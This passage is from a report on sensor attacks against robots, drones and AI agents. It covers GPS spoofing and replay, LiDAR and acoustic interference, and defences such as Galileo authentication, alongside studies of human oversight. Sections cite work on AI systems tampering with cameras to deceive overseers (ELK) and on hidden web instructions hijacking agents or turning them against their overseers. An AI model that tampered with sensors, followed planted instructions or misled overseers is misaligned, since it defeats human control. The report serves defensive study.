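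A manager who doesn't know whether any of a robot's sensors is wrong can still reduce risk by limiting the robot's speed, because a slower robot usually does less damage whatever the cause of the error. I think this is a good reason to use such limits. But some limits depend on the sensors that an attack affects. A drone that has to stay inside a boundary on its map will cross the real boundary if its satellite position is false, and a robot that slows down near people will not slow down for someone its LiDAR has missed.

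### Instruments for things that people cannot sense

People have long used instruments to supervise things they cannot sense. With them, a nurse can safely monitor a patient's blood oxygen, and a pilot can fly safely in cloud without seeing the ground. Oversight can therefore work even when a signal is imperceptible. It matters more whether the overseer's instrument can be wrong for the same reason as the machine.

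Suppose a robot's position sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If the overseer's display repeats its reading, the robot and the overseer are wrong together 1% of the time. If the overseer has a separate instrument that is also wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong together only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or once in 10,000 readings.

An attack can make the errors related, because one transmitter can reach every receiver nearby. A second instrument therefore helps most if it relies on different physics. The false signals aboard the yacht misled both of its GPS antennas, but a magnetometer kept one of the home-built drones flying when sound disturbed its gyroscope.

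Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop with software agents is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They object that current agents show overseers the agent's processing as the agent itself presents it. A map that shows only a robot's own estimate of its position has the same fault.

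### Judging behaviour without seeing the inputs

An overseer may not need to know anything about infrared pulses. If a car is heading for a pedestrian and not slowing down, the safety driver should brake whatever the cause. This is probably the best objection to the argument, and it often holds for people near the machine.

How much a machine's behaviour reveals depends on how much more likely that behaviour is during an attack than at other times. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

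odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(behaviour | attack) / *P*(behaviour | no attack)

A working car rarely drives towards a pedestrian in plain view, so this behaviour is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the cause may not be an attack. Braking on an empty road is weaker evidence, because a stray reflection can also cause it. The survey drone's icon stays on its planned line with or without a false satellite signal, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the operator learns almost nothing from watching the icon about whether the displayed position is correct.

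Recognising bad behaviour also requires knowing what good behaviour looks like. Someone beside a robot can see whether its path is clear, but a supervisor who sees only the robot's internal map has to judge its movements against that map. If the map contains a false obstacle, a detour around it looks sensible to the supervisor.

Even clear evidence may come too late for a person to act on it. In the LiDAR road tests, a driver might have had only about three seconds to respond. The overseer also has to be watching at the time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that operators get less practice as an automated system does more, and so are less prepared when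 it fails.

Stopping the machine at the first sign of odd behaviour would save time, but an attacker could then halt a delivery robot just by making it behave oddly.

### What each overseer could perceive

The table shows the most direct evidence of an attack that each kind of overseer could have. This may be the signal, its effect on the data, or only the machine's resulting behaviour. "Inferred" marks a conclusion I drew from how the attacks work.

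| Overseer | Satellite navigation | LiDAR | Sound | Electromagnetic interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person beside the machine | Behaviour only | Behaviour only (inferred) | The signal if it is audible, otherwise behaviour only (inferred) | Behaviour only (inferred) |
| Remote supervisor | Effect on the data, if the screen also shows a camera picture | Effect on the data, if the screen shows raw points or a camera picture (inferred) | Effect on the data, such as blurred video or a false line in a transcript (inferred) | Effect on the data, such as stripes in raw video (inferred) |
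| Person who approves actions | Nothing, unless the request includes a second source (inferred) | Nothing, unless the request includes a camera picture (inferred) | Effect on the data, if the request includes the video or transcript (inferred) | Effect on the data, if the request includes the raw image (inferred) |
| Later reviewer | Effect on the data, if the position jumps or another record disagrees | Effect on the data, if the log keeps raw points or video (inferred) | Effect on the data, though it may look like wind or shaking (inferred) | Effect on the data, if the log keeps raw images (inferred) |

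Thirteen of the 16 entries are inferences. The other three are based on the drone that visibly descended at White Sands, the Duke experiment with camera pictures, and the impossible jumps that researchers found in aircraft broadcasts. An entry means only that evidence would be available, not that anyone would notice it.

People can perceive the signal itself only if it is audible sound and they are close enough to hear it. A remote supervisor who sees raw data can have better evidence than someone beside the machine, as with the robot arm. People who approve actions in advance are in the worst position, because they have no behaviour to judge yet and the request usually contains the robot's conclusions rather than its sensor readings.

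Later reviewers can notice patterns that nobody watching a single machine would see, although they cannot prevent the first accident. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which means reviewing a system's performance over days or weeks and changing the system to prevent future harm. For example, a false position from one aircraft might be caused by a faulty receiver, but if many aircraft report the same impossible jump in the same area, a transmitter on the ground is a much better explanation.

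### When a second source disagrees

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem in which the AI system falsifies the sensor readings. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that predicts what sensors such as cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so that people see a pleasant scene whatever is really happening. The problem is how to train the model to report the information it has about events off camera.

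One proposal is to hold back a sensor as a check. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues that the planner will not fake this sensor's readings if doing so would take any resources it could use for its own goals. But the essay adds that a thief might want to fool the human overseer and would then try to screen every sensor. Someone attacking a robot is in the same position. A held-back sensor may still catch them, but only if they don't know about it or cannot affect it.

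People could also rely on the same sensors as the AI, so that tampering with them would damage the AI's ability to act. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that the AI may stop using those sensors. Sharing sensors also helps an outside attacker who wants the robot to act badly, because the same false signals deceive the overseer.

When two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The yacht's crew, for example, had an innocent explanation for the turns they felt. A second source therefore helps most when the overseer already knows which attacks could affect that source.

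### A game in which the robot knows more than its operator

A false signal leaves the robot and its operator equally ignorant. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the robot has found a danger that its operator cannot see. The asymmetry is two-sided because the robot knows whether its proposed action is safe, while the operator knows how much each possible outcome matters. A "contextual bandit" is a simplified decision problem in which actions in one round do not change the physical situation at the start of the next.

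Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a top shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors have detected that a shelf bracket is partly collapsed, which the operator cannot tell from the floor. With a sound bracket, the retrieval is worth 430 points on average. With a collapsed one, it is worth −840, because the stack will probably fall. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the expected value is

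0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

The robot can either act or ask. If it asks, the operator can trust the proposal or oversee it, which here means stopping it. An operator who learns nothing from being asked will stop the retrieval only if the chance of a hazard is above

*q*\* = 430 / (430 + 840) ≈ 0.34

Since 30% is below this threshold, the operator would let the robot go ahead. Asking would lose 100 points and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

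The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the retrieval. The robot is not sure that the operator minds a toppled stack, and puts the chance at 50%. With these figures, the agreement improves the expected result by

0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96 points

Tong concludes that designers should make a robot's questions credible, for example by keeping them scarce enough to be informative.

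The model assumes that the robot's information is correct and that the robot and operator want the same outcome. Tong does not consider false sensor readings, but the example is easy to extend. Suppose the robot detects only a share *r* of real hazards, still asks whenever it detects one, and never raises a false alarm. If it stays silent, the chance that a hazard is present is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *qr*)

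where *q* is the chance beforehand. A robot that detects every hazard brings this to zero, so its silence means the shelf is safe. If an attack hides every hazard, *r* is 0 and the chance is still 30%. An operator who relies on the agreement would nevertheless take the silence as proof of safety. Credible questions help when the robot has good information, but they make its silence more misleading when it has been deceived.

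The operator in the model also cannot override a robot that acts without asking. Real overseers often can, so the model describes a particularly weak form of oversight. The operator can still learn from results. A collapsed bracket leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item in 90% of retrievals, and a sound one never does, so one accident reveals the hazard. But the operator learns this only after an accident, and the hazard in the model is permanent, whereas an attacker can switch off a false signal before anyone investigates.

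### How checking fails when the evidence is readable

Oversight can also fail when people are able to perceive the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each, in which they used an AI agent to write short Python programs. In two of the tasks, the agent produced a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could find all the evidence they needed by reading the code, testing it and asking the agent about it.

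They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. The drone operators at Duke did much better, but an alarm had shown them where to look.

A lack of checking explained few of the participants' failures. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but they tested something that the task's requirements made risky in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

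A robot's overseer also has to choose the right check. Studying the survey drone's battery, speed and reported position would not reveal the error, however closely the overseer looked.

Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so we can infer little about other kinds of work from the overall 39%.

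Better displays do not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser, an independent check already on the screen, showed only two.

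For the last study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. These estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which a robot with false sensor data may also do.

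Experienced users take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, mostly from one large technology company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time when the tests are good, but tests can miss errors, just as a robot can have a fault that triggers none of its warning lights.

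These studies show that making evidence visible is only part of the task, because someone still has to look for it and understand what it means. They don't establish how often people would miss a sensor attack. The programmers had several minutes to look for an error, and a robot that hits a wall is easier to notice than a missing refund.

### Web pages that agents and people read differently

Software agents, like robots, can receive inputs that people cannot perceive. A person sees a web page as the browser displays it, but an agent may read the page's code, which can include text that the browser does not show. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how attackers can use this difference to give an agent instructions that its overseer never sees. Images and audio can also carry instructions that a model follows but a person does not notice.

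Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed AI models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In another benchmark, attackers partly took control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios by planting simple instructions in web content, but they achieved their full goal much less often.

A website can also detect that its visitor is an agent and send it a different page. An overseer who independently opened the same address to check the agent's work would then see a harmless version instead of the page the agent had read.

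Hidden text is easier to investigate afterwards than a false laser pulse. If the agent's software saves the exact page it received, a reviewer can find the hidden instruction. A robot's log can save what the LiDAR reported but not the light that reached it, so the reviewer cannot examine the original signal.

Franklin and colleagues also expect attacks that use a compromised agent against its overseer. The agent might send so many requests that the overseer stops reading them, or write a technical summary that makes a harmful action look routine. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin said that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes attacks on the overseer as more theoretical and largely unexplored, and most of its evidence concerns attacks on the agent.

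### Reading the reasoning of a deceived model

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can check that text as well as the action. This can help when the text reveals the problem, as GPT-4o's explanation did in one of the tests with misleading signs.

A robot can reason honestly and logically from false sensor data and still cause harm. "The lane is clear, so I will continue" is a sensible conclusion from a point cloud that omits a pedestrian. A person who reads this reasoning will find no mistake unless they know from another source that the lane is not clear.

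Research on robots' written reasoning mostly looks for faults other than false sensor input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a driving model's stated reasons depend on the scene in front of it. One of its methods edits a written description of the scene so that it no longer supports the model's justification, for example by changing a crossing vehicle into a parked one. This helps test for explanations that merely sound good. But a model that has received a false scene could pass such a test, because its reasons would follow from that scene.

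Monitoring can improve behaviour when the fault lies in the reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) presents a program that predicts from a partly written chain of reasoning whether the finished chain will be correct, and steers the model if necessary. This reduced the collision rate by 30.4% on difficult cases in simulation. The results also showed that making the reasoning more correct does not automatically improve behaviour, so a monitor has to be tested on what the machine does as well as on what it writes.

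People may not read the reasoning at all. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped it or gave up because there was too much of it or it took too much time or attention.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a problem in which the model has information about the tampering and people need a way to get it out, but a model fully deceived by false data has no such information. Even complete honesty from the model, or a perfect method for reading its internal workings, would reveal only that it takes the lane to be clear.

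Oversight is more promising when the model is only partly deceived. If its camera shows a pedestrian and its LiDAR does not, the conflict may appear in its reasoning or internal data even if it then decides to trust the LiDAR. An overseer would want to know about that decision, but a short summary might leave it out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find both the consequential choices that an agent did not point out to its user and evidence that the user can check. Zhu and Cai similarly count success and compliance as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm them. For the hidden pedestrian, that evidence could be the camera image, if the attack has not affected it too.

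## How well technical defences work

An overseer can use only the evidence that an attack leaves intact, so engineers also try to keep false signals from misleading the machine. They can do this in the sensor, the satellite signal, the software that combines readings, or the AI model that acts on them. Many of the stronger defences add something that an attacker cannot predict, such as a random pulse or a secret code. This makes a signal hard to counterfeit, but an attacker can still drown it out without predicting anything.

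### Filters and shields

A filter can remove a false signal only while that signal still differs from a real one. In the microphones that accepted ultrasonic commands, the ultrasound had turned into a signal resembling speech before it reached the filter. Xiao and colleagues therefore list remedies for each stage of a sensor, including transducers that barely respond to ultrasound and amplifiers that distort less.

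Barua and Al Faruque compare 15 published defences and what each leaves exposed. Filters do not help against signals in the same frequency band as the real measurement, because they would remove the measurement too. Many of the defences also fail when a strong signal saturates the sensor, because no later processing can recover the true value.

Changing when a sensor takes its readings can cancel some false signals. Trippel and colleagues proposed this for the accelerometers they had deceived with sound. Suppose the sound adds a vibration *A* sin(*ωt*) to the true acceleration *s*, and the sensor averages two readings taken half a vibration apart:

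½[*s* + *A* sin(*ωt*)] + ½[*s* + *A* sin(*ωt* + π)] = *s*

Averaging the two readings cancels the vibration as long as the true acceleration hardly changes between them. But it doesn't remove a steady false acceleration, which is the same in both readings. Some of the accelerometers had amplifiers that produced this kind of error, so those accelerometers would also need better amplifiers.

Shielding weakens a false signal before it reaches the sensor. Barua and Al Faruque call it a cheap and quick remedy for sound, ultrasound and infrared, but no shield is thick enough to stop magnetic fields of every strength. If a shield lets through 1% of a field, the attacker needs a field a hundred times as strong, which may be impractical but is not impossible. The sensor also has to stay open to whatever it measures. Sealing a microphone in a box, for example, would block spoken commands as well as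 ultrasound.

Some designs measure the interference separately. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that picks up the same electromagnetic interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured, so any reading from it indicates interference. In 2021, Tu and others subtracted the measured interference from a pressure sensor's output to recover the true reading, though this also fails when the sensor is saturated.

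### Random pulses

LiDARs and radars send out their own signals, so they can vary them. If a LiDAR fires at slightly irregular times, an attacker who expects regular pulses will send false echoes at the wrong moments. A timing error *δ* moves a false point by *cδ*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an error of 10 nanoseconds moves it by 1.5 metres. Points scattered like this rarely form the outline of a car, which is why varied timing made phantom cars much less successful in tests by Sato and colleagues. But an attacker can hide a real car without creating an outline, and their flooding attack still worked on most of the newer sensors.

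*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) turns the same idea into a check called PyCRA. The sensor changes its signal at random moments and checks whether the echo changes with it. An attacker who notices the change still needs time to respond, because no physical transmitter can switch instantly, and PyCRA looks for that delay. The paper also describes a "confusion phase", in which the sensor's signal is so weak that noise helps to hide the moment of change.

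PyCRA's developers tested it on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on radio identification tags. They expect it to work for radar and optical sensors too, but did not test it on a LiDAR. It cannot protect a gyroscope or an ordinary microphone, because these do not emit a signal that could produce an echo.

### Authentication of satellite navigation

A satellite receiver doesn't send out pulses either, but the satellites' operator can put the unpredictable part into the signal. Europe's Galileo system now does this for the navigation message, the data about a satellite's orbit and clock. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) became operational in July 2025, after public tests that had begun in 2021, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*. (EUSPA is the European Union's space agency, which runs the service.)

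*First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains how Galileo authenticates its messages. Galileo calculates a short tag from the message and a secret key, broadcasts the tag, and publishes the key only afterwards. An attacker cannot calculate a valid tag until the key is public, and by then it is too late to use one.

The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. Galileo generates its keys with a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

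*K*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>*i*+1</sub>)

A receiver that already trusts the key *K*<sub>*i*</sub> applies *H* to the next published key and checks that the result is *K*<sub>*i*</sub>. An attacker would have to run *H* backwards to work out the next key in advance. The added cost can be small, since ESA (2025) reports that many receivers need only a software change.

OSNMA protects the message but not the distance measurements. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to protect those measurements by encrypting a ranging code, the pattern that receivers use to measure a signal's arrival time. A receiver records a fraction of a second of the encrypted signal and waits for the next OSNMA key. It uses that key to decrypt a copy of the code that it downloaded earlier, then checks whether the recording contains the code. Users do not have to store any secret keys.

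On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in the Netherlands and at the Jammertest site in Norway used it to calculate their positions. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that the service is due to be validated in 2027, before it becomes operational.

Outside that test, only two satellites were transmitting the signal that summer, and at most one of them is above the horizon at any time. Galan-Figueras and colleagues could so authenticate the time at a known location, but not a position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) gave 2026 as the target year for encrypting the signal on every Galileo satellite.

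SAS will also have a built-in delay. A receiver needs at least 10 seconds to confirm a measurement and can make a new check every 30 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers at least 150 metres before the first result and 450 metres between checks. That may be good enough for a survey flight, but a drone about to land needs a result sooner.

The United States is further behind with civil GPS. A presidential directive calls for a strategy to authenticate both the data and the signals, but in April *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was still working with the defence and transportation departments on a technical approach and a plan.

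The experimental American satellite NTS-3 went into orbit in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). It is meant to test Chimera, a method that authenticates orbit data and distance measurements together, according to The Cipher Brief. Five months before the launch, the Space Force was still considering how to build the satellite's technology into future GPS satellites (Albon, 2025, *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*).

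Galileo may help GPS users in the meantime. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes plans for Galileo to broadcast authentication for GPS navigation data, but this would not protect GPS distance measurements.

### Jamming and replayed signals

Authentication can confirm that a signal is genuine, but it cannot recover a signal that jamming has drowned out. IALA, an international organisation for marine navigation aids, notes that OSNMA helps to detect spoofing but does not prevent it or protect against jamming.

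Jamming can also make authentication fail. Researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, reproduces their summary in *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). The receiver kept tracking satellites, but authentication failed for some of them even though there were no false signals. An overseer who sees "not authenticated" on a display therefore cannot conclude that someone is spoofing the receiver.

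Automatic detectors can also confuse jamming with spoofing. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports tests of four receivers at Jammertest. The receivers mostly classified jamming correctly, but one receiver's accuracy fell to 50% under two kinds of jamming because it falsely reported spoofing.

A replayed signal can pass authentication because its message really does come from a satellite. Suppose someone picks up genuine signals with an antenna at *x*<sub>a</sub> and rebroadcasts them, which delays them all by *τ*. For each satellite *i*, a receiver that accepts the copies measures

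*ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> = |*x*<sub>a</sub> − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>| + *c*(*b* + *τ*)

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock, as before. The other antenna's position has replaced the receiver's own, and the delay looks like a larger clock error. The receiver therefore reports the position of the other antenna, and every message it used is authentic. Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues (2021), in *SemperFi*, make the same point about cryptographic defences in general.

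Encrypting the ranging code prevents an attacker from creating the signal in advance, but a faithful copy of the signal contains the encrypted code too. Galan-Figueras and colleagues left advanced replay attacks out of their study, but note that a receiver may be able to detect them from the signal's power or from traces of the original signal. If the receiver has a good clock, a sudden change in the calculated clock error can be another clue.

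### Antennas that sense direction

Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, whereas those from a single false transmitter come from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can tell the difference. If two antennas are a distance *L* apart, a signal travels *L* cos *θ* further to reach one than the other, where *θ* is the angle between the signal's direction and the line through the antennas. The receiver can calculate the direction from these differences and combine the antennas' outputs so that signals from a suspicious direction largely cancel out.

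Multi-antenna processing can also work against jamming, which gives it an advantage over authentication. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) addresses both jamming and spoofing. Galan-Figueras and colleagues write that such methods make a successful attack much harder. However, these methods often need extra hardware or complex software, and cannot always distinguish a subtle false signal from a genuine one with certainty.

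Lawrence reports that the Federal Aviation Administration supports work on standards for direction-sensing antennas in civil aviation. An airliner has room for several antennas, but on a small drone their size and weight are a bigger problem.

### Several sensors, one estimate

Papers on sensor attacks commonly recommend comparing readings from several sensors. Xiao and colleagues point out that this works only if some of the sensors are still reliable. That is often a fair assumption, because attacking several sensors at once is difficult. Different models of inertial sensor, for example, usually resonate at different frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect another. But interference that travels along shared wiring can reach every sensor connected to it, and duplicate sensors then give no protection.

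Sensor fusion also creates a less obvious weakness, because it does not usually give all sensors equal weight. If two sensors report positions *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, with typical errors *σ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>2</sub>, a standard way of combining them is

*x* = (*x*<sub>1</sub>/*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>/*σ*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1/*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>2</sub>²)

Sensor fusion gives more weight to sensors with smaller typical errors. Suppose a false signal puts a robot's satellite position 10 metres off while the software still assumes a typical error of 2 metres. If the robot also has a correct LiDAR position with a typical error of 1 metre, the combined position is off by 2 metres. If the LiDAR's typical error is 6 metres, the combined position is off by 9 metres, so fusion has barely corrected the false reading.

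Two studies that Xiao and colleagues review found this problem in more realistic systems. Shen and others (2020) examined software for self-driving cars that combines satellite navigation, LiDAR and inertial sensors. When the LiDAR and inertial measurements were both very uncertain, the software relied mainly on the satellite position, so a false one could determine the whole estimate. Even when a display lists all three sensors as working, they may therefore not all support the position on the map. Nashimoto and others studied a system that calculates tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer, and found that falsifying a single sensor could change the result.

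Adding a poor sensor can make matters worse, as Martin (2026) warns about bad GPS backups in *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) Policy Update*. Under the formula, this can happen when software underestimates a backup's errors and so gives the backup too much weight.

### Comparing readings with expected motion

A moving machine's next sensor readings are fairly predictable, so software can also raise an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the predicted ones. The difficulty is deciding how large a difference should trigger the alarm.

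Suppose that every 30 seconds the survey drone compares its satellite receiver's estimate of how far it has moved with the estimate from its inertial sensors. The two never agree exactly. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a distance error of ½ × 0.01 × 30² = 4.5 metres over 30 seconds, and the receiver has errors of its own. Assume that in normal flight the difference follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and that the comparisons are independent.

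Now a false signal makes the reported position drift sideways at 0.2 metres a second. This adds 6 metres to each difference, and after ten minutes the reported position is 120 metres off. The table shows how three alarm thresholds would perform.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in normal flight | Chance of an alarm during ten minutes of false drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 5.5 an hour | 99% |
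| 15 metres | 1 in about 3 hours | 52% |
| 20 metres | 1 in about 130 hours | 5% |

The tightest threshold nearly always raises an alarm during the attack, but it also has a 61% chance of raising a false alarm in any ten minutes of normal flight, so operators would soon stop trusting it. The loosest threshold hardly ever raises a false alarm, but 19 times out of 20 the drone ends up 120 metres off course without an alarm. All three thresholds would detect a sudden jump of 100 metres. Slow drift is hard to detect because the 6 metres it adds are barely more than the usual variation.

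Comparing over a longer period does not necessarily help. In 60 seconds, the false drift adds 12 metres, but the same acceleration error causes an error of 18 metres, because its effect grows with the square of the time. Software can instead add up the differences from many comparisons to look for a steady trend, but a steady fault in an inertial sensor can also produce such a trend.

### A drone that tests its own receiver

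Sathaye and colleagues designed SemperFi, a satellite receiver for drones, to find out which source is wrong when satellite and inertial readings disagree. When the receiver detects possible spoofing, the drone stops and then flies a short random pattern. An attacker does not know the pattern in advance, so the false signals cannot match it. If the satellite track differs from the track the inertial sensors measured, the receiver is following a false signal.

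The manoeuvre takes about 10 to 20 seconds, short enough for the inertial sensors to remain accurate. It also avoids the danger of simply discarding the stronger of two signals, which might be the genuine one.

SemperFi then reconstructs the false signal and subtracts it from everything the antenna received:

*S*<sub>genuine</sub> = *S*<sub>received</sub> − *S*<sub>false</sub>

Most sensors cannot separate a false signal from the real one once the two have mixed, but satellite signals have a known structure, so the receiver can estimate the false signal's strength and timing.

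The researchers tested SemperFi with simulators, real drones and public recordings of spoofing. In most attack scenarios, it recovered the position to within 20 metres, and did so in less than 10 seconds on small computers that a drone can carry. An error of that size might ruin a survey but would usually let the drone fly home.

The method requires a drone to interrupt its work and have space to manoeuvre, so a drone could not use it while flying between buildings. SemperFi also does not address jamming. It relies on genuine inertial readings as a check, so someone could undermine that check by using sound to disturb the gyroscope.

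### Training robot models on damaged images

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models may learn to cope with some attacks. Lu and colleagues retrained the four models in *Phantom Menace* on a mixture of 70% ordinary data and 30% data damaged by their simulated camera attacks, a method called adversarial training. They chose the kind and strength of attack at random.

The table shows the average success of two of the models in simulation, under medium-strength attacks, before and after the retraining.

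| Attack | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% | 97% | 96% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| Light projection | 42% | 45% | 96% | 96% |
| Laser stripes | 24% | 68% | 90% | 96% |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 43% | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4% | 16% | 75% | 93% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% | 68% | 97% |

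Retraining greatly improved OpenVLA's performance against blur and laser stripes, but only slightly against projected images. The retrained model still failed most tasks when truncation mixed parts of different frames. OpenVLA-OFT recovered almost completely from every attack in the table after retraining. π0 and π0-fast had performed fairly well at this attack strength before retraining, and neither gained more than 8 percentage points on average against any attack.

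Lu and colleagues put the average loss on undamaged tasks at about 3%. That matches their result for OpenVLA, but the average over all four models in their results is only 1.4 percentage points. The losses were uneven, though, and π0's success rate on long tasks fell from 85% to 77%.

Lu and colleagues tested the retrained models only in simulation, so their results do not show how the models would perform on a real robot. Several camera attacks that had looked mild in simulation stopped the physical arm almost every time, so the gains from retraining might be smaller on hardware. The retraining did not cover false or drowned-out voice commands.

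Greater robustness can make attacks harder for the overseer to notice. A robot that keeps working under attack is safer in most situations, but sometimes a malfunction is the only sign of the attack that a person beside it can see. If the robot withstands a mild attack without reporting it, nobody may investigate before a stronger one.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can work well against existing attacks but fail once attackers adapt to it, so the best evidence comes from tests in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Shoukry and colleagues and Sathaye and colleagues both assumed such an attacker. Galileo's methods are also public, so their security depends on keys that stay secret until Galileo publishes them.

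PyCRA was designed to withstand informed attackers, but Barua and Al Faruque report that Shin and others bypassed its authentication with a low-cost circuit. Barua and Al Faruque concluded in 2022 that no effective, robust and general defence existed against spoofing sensors that send out their own signals.

Sato and colleagues defeated coded LiDAR pulses by adapting their attack to the way the sensor scans. Manufacturers had not designed the pulses to resist attackers. The adversarial training in *Phantom Menace* has not been tested in a comparable way, because the simulated attacks used to test it were of the same six kinds as those in the training data and were not adapted to the retrained models.

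### What the defences cost

Xiao and colleagues rate defences against out-of-band signals by the skill they require, their cost, how much they interfere with normal use, and how much upkeep they need. The table gives their ratings for six common defences.

| Defence | Skill required | Cost | Interference with use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transducers that respond to less | Moderate | Low | Low | Medium |
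| Better filters | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |
| Shielding | Moderate | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Randomised sampling or pulses | Moderate | Low | Medium | Low |
| Redundant sensors | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Anomaly detection | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |

These are broad judgements, and they do not cover satellite authentication. They suggest that manufacturers should start with the cheap improvements inside the sensor, although some are possible only in a new design. Redundant sensors, which can also give an overseer an independent check, are the most expensive option in the table. Adding an inertial sensor to a drone, for example, means changing the circuit board and the flight software.

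Backups also need long-term maintenance. American airliners can fall back on radio beacons on the ground when GPS fails, but Lawrence reports that most of these systems are more than 30 years old and becoming unsustainable. There are more than 700 of one type, and developing a full replacement for it is currently unaffordable.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a cheaper form of redundancy: a single accelerometer containing several moving parts with different resonances, so that a sound that disturbs one part leaves another working. For sensors already in use, they ask manufacturers to at least list known weaknesses in the data sheet. A robot's designer could then choose a second sensor with different ones.

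## Displays, training and rules for overseers

A second sensor helps overseers only if they receive its readings in a usable form. The survey drone's operator had a correct camera picture, but nothing on the screen indicated that it didn't match the map.

### Making sensor trouble readable

The simplest aid is a warning. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from the air traffic control trade body CANSO, reports that aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew.

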